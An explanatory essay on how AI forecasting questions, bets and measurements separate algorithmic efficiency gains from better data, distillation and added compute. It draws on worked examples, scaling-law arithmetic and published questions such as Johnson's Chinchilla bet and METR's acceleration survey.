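# How forecasting questions separate algorithmic gains in AI from better data, distillation and added compute

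## Why forecasters try to isolate algorithmic gains

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a deadline and a definite set of possible answers. Forecasters assign probabilities to the answers. After the deadline, somebody settles ("resolves") the question using written rules, called resolution criteria, and scores the forecasters. Many of these questions are now about AI, and a recurring one is whether a better algorithm will suddenly make AI systems much cheaper to train.

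Elections suit forecasting questions well because there is a list of candidates and an official body counts the votes and publishes the count. AI milestones rarely have such clear options or official results. The company that trained a system may keep the relevant figures secret, no authority certifies the result, and "performs as well as" can be defined in many ways. Questions about algorithmic gains are harder still because settling them requires identifying a cause as well as an outcome. Someone has to work out why a system took less compute to train, which means estimating how much compute the old method would have needed.

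### What goes into a trained model

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by running text through it and adjusting the parameters until it predicts the text better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that this takes. The biggest training runs take more than 10^25. Training data is the material the model learns from, which includes web pages, books and, increasingly, exercises written by experts or other models. "Algorithms" covers the rest of the method, such as the model's internal design and the procedure for adjusting its parameters. One algorithmic change was the move from LSTMs, an older design that works through text one word at a time, to Transformers, which process a whole passage in parallel.

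Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems. Researchers compare finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

Distillation reduces the compute needed to train a model, the student, by training it on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, illustrates how large the savings can be in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His example is DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities on 3% of the teacher's compute budget. Whoever trains the student saves compute, but someone first had to use compute to train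 the teacher.

### Effective compute and the remainder

To put a clever idea and a bigger data centre on one scale, researchers use effective compute. Ho defines it as a product:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to reach any given level of performance. A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP with this method gets a model that would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP without it, so the effective compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The factor of two is the method's compute-equivalent gain.

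The definition is short, but people do not always interpret it the same way. In the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), forecasters had to imagine a "3X acceleration of progress". The study's designers worked on the wording with outside experts and defined the phrase by the growth of effective compute, but they still saw signs that some participants had understood it differently.

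The usual account of AI progress has three parts: compute, algorithms and data. Effective compute is C × A × D, where C is the compute actually used, A is the efficiency gained from better algorithms and D is the efficiency gained from better data. A threefold gain from data and a twofold gain from algorithms therefore multiply effective compute by six.

Most measurements are coarser than that. According to Ho, a typical study collects each model's estimated training compute, some measure of its capabilities and its release date, then calculates how fast the compute needed for a given capability has fallen over time. None of these records the quality of the data. Researchers usually group all the gains that compute doesn't explain under the name "algorithmic progress".

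In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model a system's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, as a function of training compute and algorithms, with no term for data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page likewise groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques together as gains "often called algorithmic progress". Ho has also used the phrase but now considers it a bit of a misnomer, because better data may account for most of what it covers.

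Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, counting every stage of training, falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. If the central estimate is roughly right, a tenfold drop in training compute is normal for a year. A forecasting question about breakthroughs therefore has to be narrower, such as whether one method will produce a tenfold gain within a few months.

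### One twelvefold saving, several answers

In a hypothetical case, an old model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a new one matches its performance with 5 × 10^24, one-twelfth as much. Cleaner training data cut the compute by a factor of 3, training partly on a teacher model's outputs cut it by a factor of 2, and a new training method accounts for the remaining factor of 2.

Suppose forecasters are predicting whether a "10x algorithmic jump" will happen before a certain deadline, and a new model comes out the day before that deadline.

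| What the criteria require | Gain that counts | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Same performance on at least 10 times less training compute | 12 | Yes |
| The same, leaving out gains from distillation | 6 | No |
| The same, leaving out gains from better data | 4 | No |
| The same, leaving out both | 2 | No |

The question resolves yes under the common research usage, which counts everything besides compute as algorithmic, but resolves no by a wide margin if "algorithmic" is read strictly. The threshold also matters. If it is fivefold instead of tenfold, the question resolves yes when the criteria exclude only distillation and no when they exclude only better data.

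Training the teacher also takes compute. Suppose it took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Researchers typically count only the small model's training run, as Ho points out, and by that count the reduction in compute is twelvefold. Including the teacher's run brings the total to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is only slightly less than the old model took, so the reduction shrinks to a factor of about 1.1.

In real cases, the factors may not multiply as neatly as they do in this example. The new method might double efficiency on clean data but raise it by only 50% on the old data. The gain attributed to the method would then depend on whether the developers adopted it before or after cleaning the data. An ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient and keeps the rest fixed, can show how much this matters, if someone runs it and publishes the result.

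### Who could repeat the gain

A company planning next year's budget may only care that training has become twelve times cheaper, not why. Forecasters who worry about what happens afterwards need to know the cause, because some gains are much easier to copy than others.

Developers can learn a new method from a paper or from an employee who joins from another company, and they can use it without extra chips or the originator's dataset. Good data is harder to obtain, and Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs. Distillation requires access to a teacher model. Ho also notes that if nobody has yet trained a model on more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but does not let a developer with 10^25 FLOP reach higher ones. A better method can make existing capabilities cheaper and also let that developer reach higher ones.

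Algorithmic knowledge can spread between developers, but it won't necessarily do so, because companies guard what they know. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential details that might help other developers move faster. This suggests that the company thinks rivals could use such knowledge, though some of it may not concern algorithms.

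*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* separates two effects of cheaper training. Under the access effect, more actors can afford to train a model of a given performance. Under the performance effect, every actor gets a better model for the same money. Big investors in compute may therefore stay ahead and reach new capabilities first, even while older capabilities spread to everyone else. If a method leaks, it does not by itself close the gap between large and small developers, but it does make any fixed level of performance cheaper to reach. The cost of reaching a fixed level is what matters if the fear is that a small group will train a dangerous model.

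Some laws also depend on how much compute was used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI "with systemic risk", which includes models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) explains. In the worked example, the old model is well above that threshold and the new one, counting only its own run, is at half of it. A second developer who learns the new method but has neither the clean data nor the teacher would need 3 × 10^25 FLOP to match the old model, six times what the first developer used, and would stay above the threshold. Someone who heard only of a "twelvefold algorithmic gain" would badly overestimate how many other developers could now build such a model.

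### Models of AI that speeds up its own research

The cause of an AI gain perhaps matters most to people who forecast whether AI will accelerate AI research. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, has built a quantitative model of this acceleration. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the December 2025 version, which centers on effective compute, E = C × S, where C is the leading developer's training compute and S is its software efficiency.

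Chips and money drive C. Research drives S, by the rule

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

where R is research effort and β stands for how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by S shows what the rule implies: software efficiency grows at the rate R / S^β. If β is 1, for instance, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, just to hold the growth rate steady.

R depends on E, which closes the loop. With more effective compute, AI systems can take over more of the coding, and they get better at what the modellers call research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Both raise R, which raises S, which raises E again. When training compute is constant and only research taste improves, so that R rises in proportion to S^m for some number m, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to S^(m−β). If m is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes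 less time than the one before. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, this happened in 38% of the simulations, while in the median case each doubling took 20% longer than the last.

A mistake about causes goes straight into S. Somebody who feeds the twelvefold saving into such a model as pure software efficiency records about 3.6 doublings. Somebody who feeds in only the new method records one. Estimates of this kind then shape the estimate of how much progress a given amount of research buys. Ho reckons that replacing an older figure of threefold yearly progress with tenfold would raise estimated returns to research several-fold, and would make a runaway loop look much more likely. (Ho has other reasons for doubting that it will happen.)

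The AI Futures model does not separate out data. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that the model implicitly assumes data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress. Lifland guessed that modelling data properly would push the forecast dates back a bit, at least where developers cannot fully rely on synthetic data, meaning data that models write.

Forecasters of this feedback loop need to know whether AI labour could have produced a gain without more chips, which does not necessarily mean excluding everything except algorithms. AI systems might also build better training data, and Ho allows that better practice environments for models could be enough to produce a runaway loop. In the worked example, AI labour could probably have produced the new method without more chips, and quite possibly the cleaner data too. This is less clear for the teacher model, which took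 a large training run of its own.

This kind of attribution changed published forecasts in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR's estimates of the overall speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and its estimate was 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

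Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even their most aggressive forecast. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They name METR's report as the biggest single reason.

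Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as for training runs, and that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong reason to buy more. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Under that formula, doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. Once Tadepalli counts the extra research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to under half.

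## How published questions and bets have worded the milestone

The argument over Anthropic's acceleration started after the results were known. People who write forecasting questions have to decide beforehand which causes will count, and word the question so that a stranger can apply that decision years later.

To isolate a purely algorithmic jump, a question would have to exclude gains from better data, distillation and added compute. Apparently no published question states all three exclusions. Several questions and at least one public bet do this in part, but each has a different gap.

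### Everything in one number

The broadest wording comes from the pilot survey about a threefold acceleration of progress, which METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an organiser of forecasting tournaments, and published in August 2025. The participants were eight experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

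The comparison is between growth factors, so a yes is harder to reach than it may sound. If effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it grew a millionfold in all. A yes would then require another millionfold increase in two years, or a thousandfold each year.

METR defines the increase between two models with a thought experiment. A team gets the algorithms that existed when developers built the earlier model, and about three months to adapt them to a larger amount of compute. The increase is the factor by which the team would have to raise compute to match the later model. The team gets three months because developers who have tuned a training method for a small run often have to retune it for a big one. Without that time, the old algorithms would look worse than they were, and the increase would partly reflect routine engineering rather than better algorithms. A hypothetical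 panel of experts decides whether two models perform equally well.

The resulting number deliberately combines compute and algorithms, so a large increase in chips could resolve the question yes without any new ideas. Participants also forecast the components separately. Both groups thought a marked acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and considered post-training the component most likely to speed up. These component forecasts are more informative about algorithms than the headline figure.

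The imaginary team has to use old algorithms, but it is unclear from METR's summary of the definition whether it also has to use old data. Suppose a later model uses four times the compute of an earlier one, a new method that doubles efficiency and cleaner data that triples it. To match the later model, the team would need 24 times the earlier model's compute if it were limited to the old data, but only eight times if it could use the new data.

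Under this definition, matching an old model's performance with less compute does not increase effective compute. The hypothetical model that used a twelfth of the compute performs only as well as the old one, so a team with the old algorithms would need exactly what the old model used. Effective compute grows only when developers use the saved compute to train a better model. If they put the old model's full 6 × 10^25 FLOP into the new recipe, effective compute would rise sixfold, with a factor of 3 from the data and 2 from the method. They probably could not keep the additional factor of 2 from distillation, because they would need a better teacher than the one they have.

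The median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants supposed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians moved to 20.5% and 18%. Success on a benchmark of day-long research tasks gave them little information, since many expected AI systems to top it by 2027.

Eighteen people are too few to support strong conclusions, and METR calls some of the averages fragile because participants differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. Some of the spread may come from participants reading the definition differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. The definition doesn't require artificial general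 intelligence, so two people who both answered "10%" may have been predicting quite different outcomes.

### A fixed task and an old scoreboard

FRI had asked a much narrower question in 2022 as part of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters, made forecasts and argued over them in teams. For one question, which Hadshar quotes in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, they estimated the factor by which training efficiency on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, would have improved by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030 compared with AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012.

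This wording excludes gains from added compute quite well, because it measures how little compute a fixed task requires, and a company cannot improve that figure by buying more chips. Naming ImageNet also partly controls for data. But the one-sentence version that Hadshar quotes does not rule out adding other images to the training set or training a small classifier on the outputs of a larger one.

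By May 2019, the improvement over AlexNet had reached 44-fold, doubling about every 16 months. One team of forecasters extended this trend to 382-fold by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030, treating the 44-fold figure as if it dated from 2020. Starting the doublings in May 2019 instead gives roughly 800-fold by the end of 2024, so more than a year of ambiguity about the baseline date can by itself double the forecast.

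Most superforecasters expected slower progress than the earlier trend. According to Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, their median forecasts for 2024 and 2030 implied that the compute needed would halve every 1.6 years, compared with every 1.3 years in that trend. Their typical low and high forecasts implied that efficiency would grow by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year, compared with 1.4 to 1.7 for the experts. Epoch AI, which could draw on research published after the tournament, used a range of about 1.6 to 4.5 for language and vision algorithms together.

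The written arguments explain some of this caution. One team noted that nobody had submitted an entry to OpenAI's leaderboard for efficient training. Others pointed out that the reference table held only a few data points and rarely changed. In one team, the members with the lowest forecasts assumed that nobody would work further on the problem. These forecasters were partly predicting whether anyone would train an efficient image classifier and report it, not just how efficiently someone could train one. The 2024 part of the question had the same weakness. The scoreboard was last updated in 2019, so the 44-fold figure would stand unless the resolver had a new entry or a fresh measurement.

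Even a clear resolution would cover only image classification. Hadshar compared the forecasts with those of Ajeya Cotra, who had built a well-known model of when transformative AI might arrive and assumed that compute requirements would halve every 2 to 3.5 years. Cotra expected these requirements to fall faster for narrow tasks than for broad capabilities, and adjusted for this. A forecaster who uses an ImageNet figure to measure AI progress in general needs to make a similar adjustment, but there is little evidence on how large it should be.

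### A bet that excludes distillation

The terms became more precise once language models replaced image classifiers as the usual benchmark. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In the discussion below it, a reader, Peter Johnson, objected that the forecasts behind the scenario assumed much faster gains in training efficiency than anyone had demonstrated. Johnson read the forecasts as assuming that the compute needed for a given performance would fall 4.6-fold every year, and offered to bet that it would not fall even 3.5-fold.

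The bet used Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022 on 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, as its benchmark. Johnson put up $5,000 and would lose it if a model matched Chinchilla's general performance with compute savings equivalent to at least 3.5-fold a year since Chinchilla's release. From June 2025, the other side would pay Johnson $500 for each month in which no such model appeared, for up to 60 months. These payments would not cover the $5,000 until about April 2026 and could total at most $30,000.

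The terms are more careful than those of most published questions. The new model has to match Chinchilla on at least two tests: perplexity on WikiText-103 (a collection of Wikipedia articles) and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects). Kinds of tasks that nobody used as benchmarks in Chinchilla's day don't count. The taker picks an arbiter whom others can reasonably regard as fair. The model must not be "a distill or otherwise specifically optimized for such benchmarks beyond reason".

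That last condition disqualifies a distilled model altogether, which is stricter than subtracting what distillation contributed. In the hypothetical twelvefold saving, a resolver who subtracts that contribution still has a sixfold gain to count. Johnson's wording excludes the whole model, including its new method and cleaner data. This rule is easier to apply because nobody has to estimate how much the teacher helped, but it excludes real algorithmic gains whenever developers combine them with distillation, which they often have good commercial reasons to do.

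Lifland, who thanked Johnson for the nudge to spend more time on the subject, came to a similar view of distillation. In the notes *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), Lifland argued that forecasters should disallow distillation when they want to know what compute and algorithms contribute to the most advanced models.

Johnson's condition names distilled models and models tuned to the tests, but not models trained on cleaner or richer text. This is a big omission if data quality accounts for most software progress, as Epoch AI suggests. Johnson did acknowledge a related problem, that far more test questions had leaked into training data since 2022. Leakage makes a new model look better than it is, so it favours whoever takes the bet.

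The required saving also grows every month. Johnson put it at 60-fold when the bet began and 150-fold by April 2026, so a winning model could use about 10^22 FLOP at the start and about 4 × 10^21 ten months later. By June 2030 the required saving would be close to 30,000-fold, which leaves about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. With growth this fast, small errors in the dates matter. Johnson first calculated that the scenario's assumptions implied a 143-fold gain since Chinchilla, then corrected this to 114-fold because the start and end dates were off by a total of about seven weeks.

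Very few developers train language models that small and then test them on MMLU. Lifland looked for successors to Chinchilla and found only one usable comparison. Qwen-14B, a Chinese model from September 2023, scored 66.3% on MMLU to Chinchilla's 67.6% and used 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That was 2.3 times less compute after eighteen months, while a 3.5-fold yearly pace would require 6.5 times less. The smallest compute estimate Lifland found was 10^23 FLOP, about ten times what the bet allowed on its first day. Johnson could therefore collect every month because nobody had tried to reach the milestone, just as the AlexNet figure could stay unchanged because nobody had submitted an entry.

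One critic replied to Johnson that a bet on matching Chinchilla with less compute would underestimate software progress, because much of that progress lets developers reach higher performance on the same or a larger budget and does less to reduce the compute needed for old performance. Johnson answered that the forecasters had justified their assumption with Epoch AI's measurements, which track how much less compute is needed for equal performance. That seems right as a point about consistency, but it doesn't make the bet a good measure of progress at the frontier. Someone who cares mainly about new capabilities has reason to decline the bet even while expecting fast algorithmic progress.

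The choice of tests matters as much. In the evidence Lifland gathered, the compute needed to reach a given score typically fell 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year on perplexity, MMLU and a set of hard science questions, and apparently more than tenfold a year in mathematics and coding. Johnson's threshold is at the top of the range for the tests in the bet. If the bet used a coding benchmark with the same threshold, the other side would be favoured to win.

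### GPT-4, DeepSeek and the missing factor

Another participant in the discussion suggested betting on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, because perplexity and MMLU don't measure how useful a model is for software engineering or AI research. The participant proposed that, two years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, some model should already perform at least as well as GPT-4 on such tasks with a tenth of its training compute.

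Before anyone took the other side of the bet, the proposer noticed that it seemed to have resolved already. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and then R1, a version trained further in step-by-step reasoning, and both looked clearly better than GPT-4. But the compute figures, which Lifland also used, were 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 3.4 × 10^24 for V3, a 5.9-fold reduction. The proposer conceded that a yes resolution would have to depend on V3's better performance.

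The saving would reach tenfold only if GPT-4's method needed 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to match V3, which is 1.7 times what GPT-4 used. V3's lead on benchmarks may well be worth that much extra compute. But the proposal gave no rule for converting a lead into compute, and under its wording, "similarly well or better", a much better model gets no extra credit. A question with a numerical threshold needs either a rule for that conversion or a clear statement that there is none.

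Johnson also argued that GPT-4 was never an efficient model, so some of the compute saving came from avoiding waste. If a well-run training effort in 2023 could have matched GPT-4's performance with 10^25 FLOP, V3's saving over good practice at the time would be only threefold. The proposer replied that most people considered GPT-4 quite efficient for its day, although the only figures were leaked. Johnson also mentioned the common belief that V3 was distilled from other developers' models without disclosure, but did not press the point. The proposer had already assumed there was no distillation.

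V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. At Johnson's rate of 3.5-fold a year, the saving over that period would have been ninefold. The actual figures work out to about 2.8-fold a year, which Lifland treats as a lower bound because V3 was significantly better than GPT-4. At that rate, the saving over the full two years would have been about 7.6-fold, still short of tenfold.

R1 complicates the count further because DeepSeek built it on top of V3, with additional training that the proposer put at about a sixth of V3's compute. Counting both stages gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Counting only the additional training would make the reduction look much larger. Both participants accepted that V3's compute belonged in the total, but a written question cannot assume that everyone will agree on this.

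Two well-informed people looking at the same models and compute estimates could not agree whether the milestone had passed. They agreed on nearly all the facts, but not on the baseline, whether to credit surplus performance, or what to assume about distillation when the developer doesn't disclose whether it was used.

### Less data instead of less compute

A question on Manifold, a prediction market where people trade mainly with play money, is about efficiency in using data rather than compute. Its title is *Will there be a more sample-efficient pretraining algorithm than next token prediction*. The standard way to pretrain a language model is to have it repeatedly predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A more sample-efficient algorithm would learn as much from less text. The question resolves yes only if such an algorithm is widely known before 2027.

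The question's author attached several conditions. The technique has to learn from unlabelled data, meaning text to which nobody has added the right answers. Researchers must have documented how it scales, and their results must show meaningfully lower perplexity for a given amount of data, with whatever model designs are popular by 2027. It is acceptable if the technique needs more compute. It may also lose to next-token prediction on small runs, so long as the trends predict that it would win on runs of at least 10^26 FLOP and 15 trillion tokens. (The author describes this as roughly the budget of a 400-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. By the usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, such a model takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the compute figure is on the high side.)

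If a question allows extra compute, it can resolve yes for an algorithm that is less compute-efficient than the existing one. Suppose a new algorithm needs only 5 trillion tokens to reach the perplexity that next-token prediction reaches with 15 trillion, but uses six times as many operations per token. It uses a third of the data and twice the compute, so it meets the condition on data efficiency even though its compute-equivalent gain is one half, a loss. This could still be an important discovery if developers were running out of text faster than out of chips, but it would not bring a dangerous model within reach of a small group with a small budget.

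The projection to large runs is a sensible way to account for methods that help only at scale, which a test on small models would miss. But it also means that nobody has to compare the methods directly in large runs. Researchers instead fit a curve to smaller runs and extend it, and curves that fit those runs equally well can give different predictions for larger ones.

As a safeguard, someone must also use the technique to train a model that qualitatively matches or exceeds GPT-4. If the other conditions are met by the end of 2026, developers have until July 2027 to produce this model. But the conditions don't limit how much data or compute it may use. The model would prove that the technique works in a large system, but the evidence for greater efficiency would still come from the curves. GPT-4 is also an old target by now, and a developer with a mediocre algorithm and a large budget could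 probably match it.

The condition about unlabelled data only weakly excludes gains from better data. It rules out exercises with expert-written answers, but not carefully filtered text or text written by another model, so a student model could learn from a teacher model's plain text and arguably still satisfy it. Training both algorithms on the same text would be a better safeguard, because good text would help both and the difference between their curves would come from the algorithm. The author does not explicitly ask for this, although any careful study would probably do it.

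Machine-learning researchers must also accept the technique as broadly superior, which may be the hardest condition to judge. In July 2025, traders gave a 43% chance that all the conditions would be met.

### Who made the improvement

Another Manifold question, *Most improvements in best AI systems direct result of the prior generation*, reproduces the wording from AI researcher Nicholas Carlini's collection of forecasting questions. It depends mainly on whether the previous generation of AI systems produced the gain, and less on whether the gain came from algorithms, data, distillation or compute.

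Carlini explains the idea with computer chips and dinner plates. Engineers use today's chips to design better ones, but having plates doesn't help anyone make more plates. A significant improvement counts if developers achieve it by using an existing AI system to find a better model design, write faster training code, select training data or write synthetic data. It also counts if they use the system for some form of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Spending more money to train on faster chips doesn't count.

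On the natural reading of Carlini's criteria, gains from data and distillation therefore count, though a strict question about algorithms would exclude them. A student model that learns from text written by last year's model qualifies because the previous generation helped improve it. Even a brilliant new algorithm doesn't qualify if a person devised it without AI help. This is a reasonable way to sort cases for someone worried about AI systems improving themselves, but it is a different question from how much algorithms have improved.

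The wording also covers much ordinary practice. A commenter on the market pointed out that developers had already been using synthetic data for several years. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the contribution, which the title describes as "most improvements" and the criteria as "the main reason".

Asking whether AI was the main reason for an improvement and asking whether it produced most of the improvement can give opposite answers. Suppose a new generation of models uses four times the compute of the last one. Efficiency triples because of training data that the old models wrote and selected, doubles through distillation from those models, and doubles again through a method invented by people. Effective compute has then grown 48-fold. Since the factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives compute 36%, the AI-made data 28%, distillation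 18% and the human method 18%. The previous generation's data and distillation together account for 46% of the improvement, which makes that generation the main reason for it, but not the source of most of it.

Reports about how much AI speeds up research can be misread in a similar way. If a company improves its models twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, as METR tentatively estimated for Anthropic in 2026, then AI accounts for only 40% of the total pace, assuming it contributed nothing earlier. A resolver who read "80% of the acceleration" as "80% of the improvement" would settle Carlini's question the wrong way.

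In September 2025, market prices implied a 41% chance of a yes by the start of 2027 and a 66% chance by the start of 2030. Only a handful of people had traded, so the prices reflect little more than a few individuals' opinions.

### The exclusion nobody has written

A question writer could build most of a strict question from these wordings. Added compute is fairly easy to exclude, because the writer can hold performance fixed and count the FLOP needed to reach it. Johnson excluded distillation in half a sentence. Better data is harder to exclude, and the closest anyone has come is to name a dataset, as in the AlexNet question, or to require unlabelled text.

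| Question or bet | What counts | What it excludes | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and FRI survey, 2025 | Growth in effective compute, from any mix of chips and better methods | Gains that an old team could match with about three months of adaptation | Whether the old team may use new data; how to treat a teacher's compute |
| Tournament question on AlexNet, 2022 | Less compute for the same ImageNet task | Bigger training budgets; progress on other tasks | Extra pictures; teacher models; what to do if nobody updates the figures |
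| Johnson's bet on Chinchilla, 2025 | Chinchilla's performance with compute falling 3.5-fold a year | Distilled models; models tuned to the tests; newer kinds of task | Better training data; how to show that a model is not distilled |
| Counterproposal on GPT-4, 2025 | GPT-4's performance on agentic tasks with a tenth of the compute | Nothing in the wording, though the proposer assumed no distillation | Credit for better performance; whether GPT-4 was an efficient baseline |
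| Manifold question on sample efficiency | Lower perplexity from the same amount of data, even at a higher compute cost | Labelled data; methods with no projected advantage on very large runs | Cleaner or synthetic text; teacher models; how large a "meaningful" gain is |
| Carlini's question on Manifold | Any significant gain that the previous AI generation produced, including better data | More spending on faster chips; ideas people had without AI | How to divide a joint gain; whether "most" means more than half |

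## How the size of a jump is measured

The GPT-4 bet ran into trouble partly because its wording had no rule for turning a lead in performance into an amount of compute. Researchers do have such a rule. They take the compute an old method needs to reach some level of performance and divide it by the compute a new method needs to reach the same level:

compute-equivalent gain = C_old / C_new

If the old method needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain pretraining loss and the new one needs 2 × 10^24, the gain is 3. A gain below 1 means the new method is less efficient. Using the formula requires judging when two models perform equally well, which is fairly easy with a loss and much harder with a set of benchmarks.

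### Small cuts in loss, large multiples of compute

Developers seldom train two methods to exactly the same loss. They usually give both the same budget, see which ends with the lower loss, and estimate how much more compute the other would have needed. For this they use a scaling law, a curve that they fit to training runs of different sizes:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

The loss L depends on training compute C as L = E + A × C^(−α). E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. A × C^(−α) is the reducible loss, and α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

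Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so a new method with a gain of 10 has to cut the reducible loss by about 11%. If it cuts the reducible loss by only 5%, the old method would need k times the compute to match it, where k^(−0.05) = 0.95, so k = 0.95^(−20), or about 2.8.

On such a flat curve, a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the gain. The exponent matters just as much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 for small modern Transformers, while DeepMind's Chinchilla study, using different text and tokenization, found 0.154. With these exponents, a 5% cut gives a gain of only 1.7x or 1.4x respectively, and a tenfold gain requires a cut of 19% or 30%.

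The irreducible loss, E, is also an estimate, and published values run from about 1.7 to 2.0. Consider a model with a total loss of 2.4 and an α of 0.05. If E is 1.9, the reducible loss is 0.5, and a method that lowers it by 0.054 has a gain of 10. If E is 1.7, the reducible loss is 0.7, and the same drop gives a gain of only 5. In practice, a researcher who changed E would also refit the exponent, which reduces the effect, and Gundlach and colleagues found that their totals did not depend much on the choice of E. Question writers should still specify whose loss curve they will use to resolve a question.

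### AlexNet and the choice of finishing line

Training every method to the same target avoids the conversion. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers at OpenAI. They trained open-source versions of well-known designs from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, which had the right label among its top five predictions for 79.1% of ImageNet images. They calculated the training compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the dataset.

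The tournament forecasters started from this study's figures, a 44-fold improvement and a halving of compute every 16 months. EfficientNet-b0, the 2019 design that set the record, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet, and each pass took half as many operations.

The 44x figure is now dated, but the study shows how much a direct measurement can depend on details. AlexNet was originally trained for 90 passes through the data, and it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x instead of 44x. Hernandez and Brown also made the newer models' learning rate fall more smoothly during training. This barely affected final accuracy, but it often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, because the models reached AlexNet's accuracy sooner.

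They worried that the rate would depend heavily on the target, so they repeated the measurement for ResNet-50, a stronger classifier from 2015. The compute needed to reach that level fell tenfold in four years, halving every 17 months, surprisingly close to the AlexNet result. (OpenAI's public scoreboard lists compute figures of 17 and 0.75 for this target, which imply a factor of 23, but the column beside them gives 10. A resolver who relied on the scoreboard would have to choose between the two factors.) In English-to-French translation, the compute fell much faster, 61-fold in three years.

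Epoch AI objected that this kind of measurement is sensitive to the choice of benchmark and threshold. An old design can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, so the newer design does not look much better. If the target is close to today's best performance, the old design might need vastly more compute or never get there, and the measured gain becomes enormous or undefined. Epoch AI fitted a model to about a hundred vision systems and found that the estimated pace of progress could vary by around a factor of ten between easy and difficult thresholds. It estimated that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes the 16 months from AlexNet.

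Hernandez and Brown got nearly the same answer for two targets on one test, so the factor of ten is not inevitable. But their method only measures progress after some system has reached a capability. It leaves out what the first system to get there contributed, which they thought was probably the larger part of algorithmic progress. For example, they noted that scaling a 2013 game-playing system up to the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat top human Go players, could easily have required at least a thousand times the compute AlphaGo used, and nobody would ever run that experiment.

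A forecasting question is safer if its target is a performance level that the old method has actually reached, because the numerator of the gain, the compute the old method needed, is then a measured value. The drawback is that the question will miss a method whose main benefit is to make new levels possible.

### Gains that grow with the training run

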